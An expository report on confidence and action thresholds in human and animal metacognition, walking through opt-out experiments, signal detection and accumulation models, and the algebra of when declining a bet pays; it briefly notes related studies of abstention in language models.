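# Confidence and Action as Two Stages of Metacognitive Decisions in Humans and Animals

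## What are the two stages, and what would make them separate?

Metacognition is the ability to judge how well one's own mind is working and to use that judgment. People rely on it when they reread a page they did not take in, or seek a second opinion on a diagnosis they doubt. Much experimental work on metacognition concerns confidence, an internal estimate of the probability that one's choice is correct. Monkeys and rats cannot report their confidence in words, but they can act on it by turning down a risky bet or by no longer waiting for a reward that only a correct choice would bring.

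Experiments of this kind involve a first-order decision, which is about the world (do these dots move left or right?), and a meta-decision, which is about the first-order decision (stand by it, or not?). According to two-stage models, the brain forms its confidence in the first-order choice and then compares that confidence with an action threshold. The subject stands by the choice if confidence is above the threshold and does something else if it is below. Showing that a brain contains two parts that correspond to these stages is much harder than writing down the model, and researchers do not all mean the same thing by "two-stage" or "separate".

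### One trial, from stimulus to action

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two rhesus monkeys on an opt-out task, in which the subject may decline the first-order decision for a smaller, certain reward. The monkey fixes its gaze on a point, and two targets appear on opposite sides of the screen. A patch of flickering dots then appears for 100 to 900 milliseconds, with some percentage of the dots moving together in one direction. After the dots vanish, the monkey has to hold still for another 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. On a random half of trials, a third target, the "sure target", appears during this delay, at least half a second after the dots vanish. When the fixation point disappears, the monkey answers with an eye movement. Choosing the correct direction earns a liquid reward, while choosing the wrong one leads to a short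 time-out and no reward. Choosing the sure target always earns a reward, but only about 80% as much as a correct answer.

Because the sure target appears late, the monkey does not know while the dots are moving whether it will be able to opt out, so it has to decide on a direction on every trial.

The two-stage account supposes that neurons that respond to motion supply noisy evidence about the dots. The brain combines this evidence into a decision variable, the summed evidence for one direction over the other, and the sign of this variable determines the first-order choice. Confidence formation turns the state of the decision variable, perhaps with other cues, into a probability of being right. If the sure target is on the screen, the monkey takes it when that probability is below the action threshold. Kiani and Shadlen's own model of the task has this form.

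Signal detection theory, one of two standard theories of the decision variable, treats the evidence on a trial as one noisy number that the observer compares with a cut-off. For the moving dots, Shadlen and Kiani (2013), in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, take this number to be the difference in firing between neurons that prefer rightward motion and those that prefer leftward motion, with the cut-off at zero. Errors happen when noise pushes the difference to the wrong side of zero.

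Signal detection theory has no account of how long a decision takes. Accumulation models supply one by letting the decision variable grow from moment to moment. In the drift-diffusion model, the best-known version, each time step adds a constant and some noise:

v(t) = v(t−1) + δ + cW

Here δ is the drift (larger for stronger motion), W is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and c sets the size of the noise. The decision ends when v reaches a bound at +θ or −θ. If the dots disappear before that, the sign of v determines the choice. The bound applies to evidence and ends the first-order decision, while the action threshold applies to confidence and determines what to do about that decision.

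### A worked example

The signal detection version is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that the evidence x on each trial comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and that its mean is +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left. Both directions are equally common. The observer answers "right" when x is above zero and "left" when it is below. By Bayes' rule the log odds in favour of "right" are 2x, so the probability that the chosen answer is correct is

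confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|))

On one trial x is 0.3, and the observer leans right with a confidence of 0.65. On another trial x is 1.5, and the confidence is 0.95. Suppose a correct answer earns the full reward, an error earns nothing, and declining earns a sure 80% of the reward. The action threshold is then 0.8, the confidence at which answering and declining earn the same on average. The observer declines the first trial and answers the second.

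This observer declines to answer on about a third of trials. It would be right on 84% of trials if it had to answer them all, but it is right on 93% of those it chooses to answer. Shadlen and Kiani use this comparison to test whether an animal's opting out reflects its confidence. If it does, accuracy should be higher when the animal is offered a sure bet and turns it down than when no sure bet is offered. In the example every trial is equally difficult, so an observer who could only recognise difficult stimuli would gain nothing. The gain comes entirely from knowing how the noise affected each trial.

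The example also illustrates separability, the possibility of changing one stage without changing the other. If the action threshold is lowered to 0.6, the observer answers the trial with x = 0.3, although its confidence on that trial is still 0.65. If the threshold stays at 0.8 but the observer wrongly believes that the standard deviation of the noise is 2 instead of 1, its confidence on the trial with x = 1.5 drops to 0.68 and it declines. The first-order choice stays the same in both cases. Someone who saw only a single declined trial could not tell whether the cause was a mistaken estimate of the noise or a high threshold.

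### Monitoring and control

The distinction is older than the work on moving dots. In their account of how people manage their own learning, Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object-level, where remembering and deciding happen, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. They defined two relations between the levels by the direction of information flow. In monitoring, information passes up and updates the model, and in control, it passes down and starts, continues or stops a process at the object-level. They compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

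Confidence formation is a case of monitoring, and comparing confidence with an action threshold is a case of control. In their model, a student studies an item until her judgment of how well she knows it reaches the level of mastery she has set herself, then stops. Her judgment corresponds to confidence, and the level she has set corresponds to the action threshold.

Nelson and Narens argued that control by itself yields no information about the object-level, so a system also needs a monitoring component that is "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. This argument rests on definitions, and people sometimes use it less carefully than Nelson and Narens did. It leaves open whether monitoring or control can change without the other in a real mind.

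Nelson and Leonesio instructed college students to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test. The students then recalled 49%. They may have misjudged what they knew, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have had doubts and stopped studying anyway, which would be a failure of control. The recall score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

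### Three meanings of "two-stage"

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe two stages, forming confidence and then acting on it. Their experiments concern whether language models decline questions when unsure, but they borrow the framework from research on people and animals, which they take to have shown that "confidence formation and threshold-based action selection" are separable. They state that the framework describes what is computed, not the mechanism that computes it. This report uses the two stages in the same sense and examines whether the human and animal evidence is as strong as they suppose.

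Other researchers use "two-stage" for a claim about when the evidence for confidence arrives. On this view, evidence goes on accumulating after the subject makes a choice, and confidence depends on the later total. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review several such models, among them Pleskac and Busemeyer's "two-stage dynamic signal detection" model, where confidence reflects the decision variable at the time the subject is asked how confident they are. Suppose the observer in the worked example answers "right" on x = 0.3, and then receives a second, independent sample of −0.9. Given both samples, the probability that "right" was correct is 0.23, so the observer now thinks it has probably made a mistake. Three experiments in *Post choice information integration* (2015) provide direct evidence that people use late information in something like this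 way. Changing what people could see after they had chosen affected how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The two stages can also mean a decision variable and an estimate of its reliability. *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate* (Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, 2022) fits a model of this kind to data from six earlier studies. In the model, the observer chooses by comparing the decision variable with a cut-off, then divides the distance between the two by its own estimate of how noisy the decision variable is. The result, called confidence, is a signal-to-noise ratio rather than a probability. The observer compares it with a second cut-off to report "confident" or "not confident". The model's second stage therefore includes both forming confidence and applying a threshold to act on it, which Kumaran and colleagues' framework treats as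 separate stages.

The proposals about late evidence and reliability estimates both concern how the brain arrives at its confidence. A theorist could accept one or both without taking a view on what happens when confidence meets an action threshold.

### Two boundaries

One might look for a separation in two places. The choice/confidence boundary lies between the process that makes the first-order decision and the process that estimates whether that decision was right. The confidence/action boundary lies between that estimate and whatever the subject does because of it. Evidence about one boundary does not settle the question of the other, though it is often presented as if it did.

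Kiani and Shadlen argue that the same decision variable underlies both the monkeys' choice of direction and their certainty about it, and that no separate metacognitive monitor is needed. This leaves little separation between choice and confidence, but their model still has a criterion for opting out, which one could raise or lower without changing the decision variable. Kumaran and colleagues draw answer and confidence as separate boxes but add that confidence may be a direct by-product of producing the answer.

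The opposite arrangement is also possible. A brain might compute confidence in a dedicated system, separate from the first-order decision, and that system might drive one fixed response that changing the rewards could not alter. Confidence would then be separate from the first-order decision but not, in any useful sense, from the action.

Brain damage raises the same difficulty. If an injury makes someone's confidence ratings less informative but leaves their first-order answers as accurate as before, it has separated the ratings from the choices. But the injury may have either degraded the confidence itself or made its translation into ratings erratic. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, takes the second possibility seriously for the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, which might keep the mapping between private confidence and public report stable.

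### Senses of separability

Even with the boundary fixed, "separable" can mean several things.

The two stages are separate in the computation if the best description of what the subject does has distinct quantities for each stage, and these can vary independently. In the worked example, the confidence stage has an estimate of the noise and the action stage has a threshold. A good fit to such a model does not by itself show that the subject computes confidence, because an observer who simply declined whenever |x| was below 0.69 would behave identically on every trial without computing a probability. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that a monkey could learn by association which states of its decision variable make the sure target worth taking. The two observers would behave differently only when conditions changed. If the noise doubled, an observer who applied a threshold of 0.8 to correctly computed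 confidence would start declining whenever |x| was below 2.8, while the observer with the fixed habit would still decline only when |x| was below 0.69.

Two stages are separable in behaviour if some manipulation changes a measure of one but not of the other. Fleming cites findings that separate choice from confidence in this way, in which people feel surer of recalling a word printed in larger type but recall it no better. The corresponding result for confidence and action would be that a larger sure reward makes subjects decline more often without changing a separate measure of their confidence.

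Confidence and choice would be separate in time if one came before the other. Yeung and Summerfield distinguish two kinds of theory. In one, confidence comes directly from the decision variable at the moment of choice, and in the other it depends on later processing. They count changes of mind as strong evidence that later processing sometimes matters. This kind of separation is fairly weak, though, because the accumulator that made the choice could also carry out the post-decisional accumulation. Fleming also notes that confidence may develop alongside the decision, rather than after it, and help determine when to stop gathering evidence.

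In the brain, separability would mean that different neurons or areas carry out each stage, or that interfering with one area disturbs only one stage. The evidence for a boundary between choice and confidence is mixed. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports that parietal neurons which support the accumulation of evidence also carry information, shortly before a monkey responds, about whether its choice is right. The two computations could still be separate, because one population of cells can carry more than one signal. But Fleming describes work in which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region behind the eyes, impaired confidence-guided behaviour without affecting first-order performance. This result does not show whether the silencing disturbed confidence itself or its use in guiding action.

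### The tasks

Researchers measure confidence with four main kinds of task, which differ in how much of the process from evidence to action they reveal.

In a rating task, people make a first-order decision and then rate how sure they are on a scale. Experimenters can use the ratings to measure both average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct choices from errors. Giving a rating is still an action, and the person has to decide how sure they must be to give a "4".

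In an opt-out task, the subject can take a smaller, certain reward instead of gambling on its own answer. Fleming considers opting out ambiguous. A monkey might opt out because it doubts its choice, or because it is uncertain which way the dots moved, which wouldn't require it to represent anything about itself.

In a waiting-time task, the subject makes a choice and then waits for a reward that comes after an unpredictable delay, if it comes at all. For example, a rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes to the left or right port according to which odour is stronger, and then either stays there or leaves to start a new trial. The time it is willing to wait is the measure of its confidence. *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* (Kepecs and Mainen, 2012) favours wagers like this, which are made after the decision and give a graded measure.

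In an information-seeking task, the subject can give up some time or reward for another look before deciding. Low confidence should make the extra look more attractive, but so should having to give up less for it.

Experimenters can ask people to rate their confidence and also offer them a bet, then compare their confidence with the action it is supposed to guide. With animals, the action usually has to serve as the measure of confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which adapts the rat task to language models, notes that its design measures confidence before the option to abstain appears, whereas in the animal version opting out is itself the measure. A rat that leaves the port early may doubt its choice, or it may just be less willing to wait.

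## How is confidence computed from evidence?

The observer in the worked example used Bayes' rule to turn each piece of evidence into a probability, but it could have made the same decisions by measuring how far the evidence lay from zero. Theories of confidence differ on which of these the brain does. They also differ on whether the brain accounts for time or for its own noise, and whether confidence is based on the same evidence as the choice. The answers affect the second stage too, because an action threshold is easier to set on a probability than on a distance.

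### Distance or probability

The simplest account comes from signal detection theory. Confidence is the distance between the decision variable x and the cut-off k that divides one answer from the other:

confidence = |x − k|

An observer like this does not need to know how noisy its evidence is or how hard the task is. But whenever either changes, the second stage has to find a new distance at which to act, presumably by trial and error.

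The Bayesian account makes confidence a probability, as in the worked example. For evidence with means +μ and −μ and standard deviation σ, the formula used there becomes

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ|x| / σ²))

The action threshold now depends only on the rewards. A bet worth taking at a confidence of 0.8 is worth taking whether the doubt comes from faint dots or from a mixture of smells.

Confidence in this sense is narrower than certainty because it applies only to a choice. A driver at night may assign probabilities to the different directions her car could be heading, and the width of that distribution reflects how certain she is. She has confidence only once she settles on a choice, such as veering left, even if she has not yet acted on it. With four options, she would have a probability for each but only one confidence, in the option she picked. That confidence is enough for placing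 a bet or deciding how long to wait, but if more evidence may arrive, she would also need to know which of the other options was getting closer to her choice in probability.

If every trial is equally hard, the Bayesian formula is a single increasing function of |x|, so ratings and bets can't distinguish the two accounts. The same is true if difficulty varies but the observer can't tell how hard a given trial is, because averaging over the possible difficulties still gives a single increasing function of |x|. The accounts make different predictions only when difficulty varies and the observer knows how hard each trial is.

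Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, based their test on how the cut-off for a high confidence rating should change with difficulty. For example, suppose the average evidence for "left" and for "right" lies 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations apart in the hard, medium and easy conditions. A Bayesian observer who gives a high rating whenever the odds of being correct exceed 2.7 to 1 must then set the cut-off at 2, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, respectively. An observer who keeps the cut-off at 1 in every condition starts giving high ratings at odds of 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4 to 1.

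Xue and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people each made 2,800 judgments about whether a grating tilted left or right. The gratings had three levels of contrast, and the researchers grouped the confidence ratings into six levels. For each of the ten rating cut-offs (five per answer), they divided the difference between its values in the hard and easy conditions by the sum of those values. The average change was 0.09 when they measured the cut-offs as distances and 0.44 when they measured them as log odds. They also fitted eight pairs of models that differed only in whether the cut-offs applied to the evidence or to the log odds. The evidence version fit better in every pair, by an average of 2,122 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The best evidence model fit better than the best Bayesian one for all 20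 people.

These participants could see the contrast, but nobody had told them how hard each trial was. A Bayesian observer who ignored contrast would also have kept the same cut-offs, so two new experiments provide a stronger test. In one, a cue gave the difficulty of each trial, and in the other, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time. People still barely moved their cut-offs, and the evidence models again fit the data best.

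Xue and colleagues reject a hypothesis with three parts: people know the statistical structure of the task, they estimate the probability of being correct, and their estimates are accurate. Someone who wrongly believed that all the trials were about equally hard would still estimate a probability, but would leave the cut-offs where they were. If people instead set cut-offs on the evidence, the second stage applies its action threshold directly to the decision variable rather than to a probability, and "forming confidence" amounts to little more than reading off a distance.

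### Evidence and time

People are more confident in some answers than in others, and in many experiments they are less confident in their slower answers. The drift-diffusion model has trouble explaining this if confidence reflects the strength of the evidence for the chosen option. In the model, a decision ends when the decision variable v reaches a bound, so this evidence is the same at that moment on every trial. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) points out that people should then be equally confident in every answer.

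One solution is to let confidence depend on elapsed time as well. If the observer knows the drift δ and the size of the noise c, time makes no difference, because the log odds of being correct are 2δ|v|/c² however long the evidence took to arrive. Usually the observer doesn't know the drift, since some trials are harder than others. Suppose that drifts vary from trial to trial around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the sign of the drift gives the correct answer. After t time steps,

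confidence = Φ( s|v| / (c√(c² + s²t)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s and c both equal to 1 and v at 2, confidence is 0.92 after one step, 0.84 after three and 0.75 after eight. As log odds, these are 2.5, 1.7 and 1.1. Evidence that takes a long time to build up has probably come from a weak stimulus, and with a weak stimulus there is more chance that noise pushed the total to the wrong side. The route by which v got to 2 makes no difference. Kiani and Shadlen used a map from evidence and time to log odds of this sort to model when their monkeys took the sure target.

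Another solution gives each option its own accumulator. The first accumulator to reach its bound determines the choice, and the other may be anywhere below. The psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that confidence is the balance of evidence, the gap between the two at that moment:

confidence = θ − v(loser)

If the bound is 10 and the losing accumulator has reached 3, confidence is the gap between them, 7. If the losing accumulator has reached 9, confidence is 1. Slow decisions tend to come with low confidence because the losing accumulator has had more time to gather evidence. The gap is an amount of evidence, not a probability, so the second stage must either learn which gaps are worth betting on or convert the gap into odds.

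Calder-Travis and colleagues object that separate accumulators are a poor way to make the first-order decision. Under common assumptions, the most rewarding way to choose between two options is to accumulate the difference in evidence, as the drift-diffusion model does. They therefore looked for an account of confidence that keeps a single accumulator. In Pleskac and Busemeyer's model, a single accumulator keeps running after the choice. This explains why confidence varies, but the model predicted a weaker link between confidence and response time than their data showed. In a new preregistered experiment, Calder-Travis and colleagues found the best support for models in which confidence depends on accumulated evidence with a penalty for time, much as in the formula above. People seemed to know that slow evidence deserves less trust, but the size of the penalty did not quite suit the task.

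Because of the penalty, a person's slower answers within a condition tend to be less confident, but slower people or conditions need not show lower confidence overall. If experimenters ask for accuracy rather than speed, people can move their bounds outward and collect more evidence, which makes them slower and more confident on average.

### Making the evidence noisier

According to the accumulation account, if the evidence becomes noisier but its average stays the same, the decision variable will move away from zero more quickly. It will reach a bound sooner, or be further from zero when the stimulus ends. An observer who computes confidence from v and t in the usual way should then decide faster and be more confident, despite being no more accurate.

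Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, tested this with moving dots. Normally the probability that a dot moves in the set direction is fixed throughout a trial. In their "high volatility" displays, it varied randomly from one video frame to the next, 75 times a second, around an unchanged average. When the motion was weak, this variation could reverse the direction for single frames. Recordings from motion-sensitive areas of the monkey brain confirmed that volatility increased the variance of the evidence and had little effect on its average. The evidence here is the difference in activity between groups of neurons that prefer opposite directions.

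One monkey and three people first did a version of the task in which they could answer as soon as they were ready. All four answered faster on high-volatility trials, especially when the motion was weak. No individual's accuracy changed reliably, but accuracy dropped slightly in the pooled data from all the experiments.

A second monkey, which did the opt-out task, had already completed more than 100,000 trials with ordinary dots when Zylberberg and colleagues introduced volatile dots on a random half of trials. It turned down the sure target more often on the volatile trials, although it was not systematically more accurate on them. The same three people also watched dots for 200 milliseconds, then reported direction and confidence together by looking at a point on one of two arcs. They too were more confident when the dots were volatile.

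One model could account for all of these results using a single map from evidence and time to the probability of being correct, whether or not the dots were volatile. For the second monkey, the best-fitting action threshold was 0.63, so the monkey took the sure target when its estimated chance of being correct was below that. For the people, the model was fitted only to their choices and response times, and it predicted the trend in their confidence ratings.

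To lower its action threshold on volatile trials, the monkey would first have had to recognise them. A statistical classifier could sort the trials with 90% accuracy from the motion in the display, but a model in which the monkey knew the type of trial and used the correct map for each type fitted much worse, by 252 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure similar to AIC. In another model, the monkey gradually worked out the type of trial as it watched, but in the best fit it gave only 1% weight to the correct map after a full second. Most likely, the monkey read noisy evidence as if it were ordinary evidence, formed too high a confidence and applied its usual threshold. The observer in the worked example also misjudged the noise in its evidence, but it thought the evidence was noisier than it was.

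The experiment is less informative about whether the monkey computed a probability. A monkey that turned down the sure target whenever |v| was large enough would also have turned it down more often with volatile dots. The experiment involved only two monkeys and three people, but others have found similar effects with different stimuli. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews more than 50 studies in which confidence changed without a matching change in accuracy. Rahnev thinks "variance neglect", a failure to allow fully for extra noise, is the most promising explanation for most of them. But in several studies where people judged the average colour of an array of patches, they were less confident when the colours varied more, even with accuracy held equal. Rahnev also cites evidence that people do adjust for large differences in noise, though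 not by enough.

### Confidence as reliability

If people adjust to noise at all, confidence can't be raw distance alone. Boundy-Singer and colleagues' model, which they named CASANDRE, divides the distance by the observer's estimate of the noise:

confidence = |x − k| / σ̂

The estimate σ̂ is right on average but varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation σₘ, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues call meta-uncertainty. An observer may therefore stand by its answer on one trial and decline to do so on another with identical evidence.

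Boundy-Singer and colleagues argue that confidence is an estimate of how reliably one would make the same choice again, rather than how likely the choice is to be correct. For an unbiased observer choosing between two options, the two estimates are indistinguishable. If stimuli of every strength are equally common, for example, the probability of being correct is Φ(|x − k|/σ), which is the same ratio on a different scale. The estimates differ when something biases the choice. A person with a strong bias towards "right" will answer "right" very consistently and may feel sure of it, even though the answer is wrong fairly often. Boundy-Singer and colleagues cite studies in which confidence followed consistency in such cases. Their definition also covers choices with no correct answer, such as what to order for dessert.

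In the data used to test the formula, 19 people sorted tilted gratings of varying contrast into two categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Dividing by the noise improved the fit for all 19, by a median of about 1,180 AIC points. Allowing the estimate of the noise to vary from trial to trial improved it again for all 19, by a median of 285 points. If the model is right, people should misjudge the noise more when an experiment mixes more levels of it, since there are more levels to confuse. In six experiments with a total of 160 participants and 243,000 trials, meta-uncertainty (the variability of the noise estimate) did rise with the number of levels.

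The finding that people allow for noise is compatible with how little they moved their cut-offs in Xue and colleagues' experiments, because signal detection theory measures evidence in units of the noise. If lower contrast makes the perceived tilt noisier, a cut-off that stays fixed in those units is already a cut-off on distance divided by noise. Xue and colleagues' results therefore count against the full Bayesian calculation but are compatible with the reliability account.

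CASANDRE has separate parameters for meta-uncertainty, which limits the quality of confidence, and for the cut-off a person applies to that confidence. The same cut-off can work for both clear and noisy stimuli, but a person deciding whether a bet at 80% is worthwhile still has to learn which confidence ratio corresponds to 80%.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested how well fitting the model to confidence ratings can separate meta-uncertainty from the cut-off. They took ratings on a six-point scale from 43 experimental sessions and regrouped them into four points in two ways, one mimicking a liberal rater and the other a conservative rater. Only the reporting differed, so meta-uncertainty should have stayed the same. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.84, but the conservative ones were 47% higher on average (the median increase was zero, so a minority of sessions accounted for the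 rise). In simulations, errors in estimating meta-uncertainty were also correlated with errors in estimating the cut-off. The two stages are separate in the model, and fitting it to ratings distinguishes them fairly well but not completely.

### Confidence as a judgment about one's own choice

People often know that they have made a mistake the moment they make it. This would be impossible if confidence came from exactly the same evidence as the choice. An observer choosing between "left" and "right" would pick the one it thought more likely, so its confidence in its answer could never be below 0.5.

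Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, deal with this by giving the choice and the confidence each their own variable. The true direction d is +1 for right and −1 for left. X_act is the decision variable, whose sign determines the choice a, and X_conf is the evidence available for judging that choice. In all three of their models, confidence is the probability that a matches d. The models differ in how the two variables are related:

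- In the first-order model, X_conf = X_act. This is the Bayesian account above.
- In the post-decisional model, X_conf = X_act + X_new, where X_new is evidence that arrives or gets processed after the choice. If it contradicts the choice strongly enough, confidence drops below 0.5.
- In the second-order model, X_conf and X_act are two noisy readings of the same stimulus, with standard deviations σ_conf and σ_act and a correlation ρ.

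Fleming and Daw explain the second-order model by comparing it to judging someone else's answer. You and a colleague both glimpse some moving dots, and she says "right". You did not see exactly what she saw, but you have your own impression, and you know roughly how good she is at this. Her answer is itself some evidence that the dots moved right. In the second-order model, people judge their own choices in this way:

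P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the confidence evidence shows about the direction. The second is how likely the observer would be to make this choice given that evidence and a true direction of d.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.6 and the observer has answered "right". If X_conf is 0, the confidence evidence favours neither direction, but confidence in the answer is 0.69 because the choice drew on information that X_conf lacks, and choices made with that information are usually right. If X_conf is −0.8, the probability of "right" is only 0.17 based on X_conf alone and 0.41 once the choice is included. The observer still thinks it has probably made a mistake, but it is less sure than it would be from X_conf alone.

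Only the second-order model makes the choice informative in this way. In the first-order model, X_conf is the decision variable, so knowing the choice adds nothing. The choice also adds nothing in the post-decisional model, because X_conf contains everything that was in X_act and more. But if the accumulator gradually loses evidence, or if confidence relies on a noisy copy of the decision variable, X_conf is missing some of what drove the choice, and knowing the choice helps to recover it. Fleming and Daw treat the simpler models as special cases of the second-order model, which becomes the first-order model, for example, when ρ is 1 and the two standard deviations are equal.

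If people use their own choices as evidence, they should be better at judging their accuracy after choosing than before. Fleming and Daw's simulations predict that ratings made after the choice will show higher metacognitive sensitivity but lower average confidence. They compared this with data from Siedlecka and colleagues, who had asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. People who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than people who rated it beforehand. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which self-judgments improved once people had information about their action, though confidence fell in only one of them. However, a rating made after the choice usually also comes later, which gives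 time for post-decisional accumulation, and this weakens the support that better sensitivity alone gives the second-order model.

In the model, confidence can also go wrong in two ways without changing the first-order decision. More noise in X_conf lowers metacognitive sensitivity, and mistaken beliefs about σ_act, σ_conf or ρ make the observer overconfident or underconfident.

Because confidence now runs from 0 to 1, the second stage can include withdrawing an answer or reporting an error, as well as accepting or declining a bet. Fleming and Daw set the threshold for judging a choice wrong at a confidence of 0.5, but they note that people may adjust their threshold for reporting an error when the incentives change.

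### Correct answers and errors

Many experiments on people and animals have tested whether, as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors. The fall on errors follows from signal detection theory, although one might expect a stronger stimulus to raise confidence on all trials.

Suppose the dots move right with strength μ, so that x has a mean of μ and a variance of 1, and the cut-off is zero. Let y be the distance |x|. On correct trials x is positive, and the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−y²/2 + μy). On errors x is negative, and the density is proportional to exp(−y²/2 − μy). Increasing μ shifts the distribution of y towards larger distances on correct trials and towards zero on errors. When the stimulus is strong, noise rarely pushes the evidence across the cut-off, and seldom far beyond it when an error does occur.

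| Stimulus strength μ | Mean distance, correct trials | Mean distance, errors | Mean log odds on errors if the observer knows μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 | 1.49 |

Any measure of confidence that increases with distance will show the pattern, whether or not it is a probability. The derivation assumes that the noise is roughly normal and equally large at every stimulus strength, and that the observer converts distance into confidence in the same way on every trial. The second assumption fails if the observer knows how strong the stimulus is. The last column shows a Bayesian observer that does know. It makes few errors with strong stimuli, but because it trusts strong stimuli, it is more confident in those errors than in the ones it makes with weak stimuli.

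The pattern is therefore poor evidence that a person or animal computes the probability of being correct. Fleming and Daw show that it does not distinguish between their three models either. In the first-order model, it arises for the reason just given. In the other two, X_conf also tends to contradict a wrong choice, especially when the stimulus is strong.

The pattern also does not always appear. Rahnev describes experiments in which confidence rises with stimulus strength on both errors and correct trials. This may be because people can often see how clear a stimulus is, and treat that clarity as a reason for confidence separate from the evidence for their answer.

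### Which model fits best?

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, fitted 14 models to choices and confidence ratings from three experiments with simple visual tasks. The models included plain signal detection, the Bayesian account, CASANDRE, the second-order model and Pleskac and Busemeyer's model. Shekhar and Rahnev knew of no earlier attempt to fit the second-order model to real data. In one experiment, 59 people each completed 3,500 trials at a single level of difficulty. In another, 20 people each completed 2,800 trials across three levels of contrast, and in the third, 45 people each completed 1,600 trials across eight strengths of dot motion.

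In the first two experiments, the best model was a basic signal detection model with added lognormal noise that affects confidence but not the choice. This noise grows as the evidence gets further from the cut-off. In the dot-motion experiment, the best model was a "positive evidence" model, which assumes that people base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose.

According to Rahnev, the positive-evidence model did badly in the other experiments, ranking 12th and 11th in the first two. He attributes its success in the third to confidence rising with stimulus strength even when people were wrong, which the model always predicts. He also describes a task where the model clearly fails, judging which of two circles contains more dots. His simulated observer is right 83% of the time with 100 dots against 80, and 52% of the time with 100 against 99. If confidence depends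 only on the evidence for the chosen circle, the observer is highly confident on 27% of the easier trials and 43% of the harder ones, whereas real people are more confident on the easier trials.

Shekhar and Rahnev then combined the lognormal noise with an idea from another consistently successful model, that confidence is a weighted sum of the evidence and the visibility of the stimulus. The combined model outperformed both of the models it drew on, as well as the positive-evidence model, in all three experiments. They chose its components after seeing what worked on the same data, so it needs a test on new data. Still, visibility would explain why confidence sometimes rises on errors.

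The comparison provides little information about evidence and time. Shekhar and Rahnev did not fit response times, so they left out most accumulation models and tested Pleskac and Busemeyer's model without the response times it was designed to explain. For confidence ratings alone, the results suggest that people start from something like distance, add cues such as visibility, and lose some precision in the process.

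It is much less clear which stage the noise comes from. One can describe the lognormal noise as instability in the cut-offs between ratings, which would place it in the second stage. In CASANDRE, the noise is in the person's estimate of their own uncertainty, which is part of confidence formation. When Boundy-Singer and colleagues fitted both models to an earlier data set of Shekhar and Rahnev's, they fit equally well, so the stage could not be identified from the ratings.

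## How is confidence turned into an action?

Whether a confidence of 0.7 favours answering or declining depends on the rewards or penalties for a correct answer, an error and a refusal. For simple tasks, experimenters can work out the best action threshold with a few lines of algebra and then check how close people and animals come to it.

### Declining to answer

Let c be the agent's confidence that its answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and declining earns a guaranteed r, then answering earns c on average. The agent should decline when c is below r.

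When r is 0.8, the observer in the worked example declines a third of trials. If r falls to 0.6, it declines only when the evidence lies within 0.20 of the cut-off, which happens on 10% of trials. The additional trials it answers have a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, including the one with x = 0.3, and it gets 71% of them right.

When the sure reward falls to 0.6, lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces its accuracy on the trials it answers from 93% to 87%, but it earns more, at 0.85 per trial. It would earn 0.82 if it kept the threshold at 0.8, and 0.84 if it answered everything. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether someone has set a good threshold.

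The best response to a given stimulus also varies from trial to trial because the noise varies. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes training an artificial neural network on Kiani and Shadlen's task, with a sure reward worth 0.7 of the full one. In simpler tasks, the stimulus determines the correct response, so a trainer can supply the answers for a network to copy. The correct response in this task depends on the network's own confidence, so the network had to learn by maximising its reward instead.

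Many tests charge for errors instead of paying for refusals. Suppose a correct answer gains 1, an error loses k and declining earns nothing. Answering then earns

c − k(1 − c)

on average, which is above zero when c is above k/(1 + k). If errors cost as much as correct answers earn, the threshold is 0.5. It is 0.75 if errors cost three times as much, and 0.91 if they cost ten times as much. A loss of 4 gives a threshold of 0.8, so it should lead to the same refusals as a sure reward of 0.8.

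If declining earns a reward r and each error also carries a penalty k, the threshold is (r + k)/(1 + k). Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys faced both, since a short time-out followed each error. If the time-out was as bad as losing a tenth of a reward, their best threshold was 0.82 rather than 0.80.

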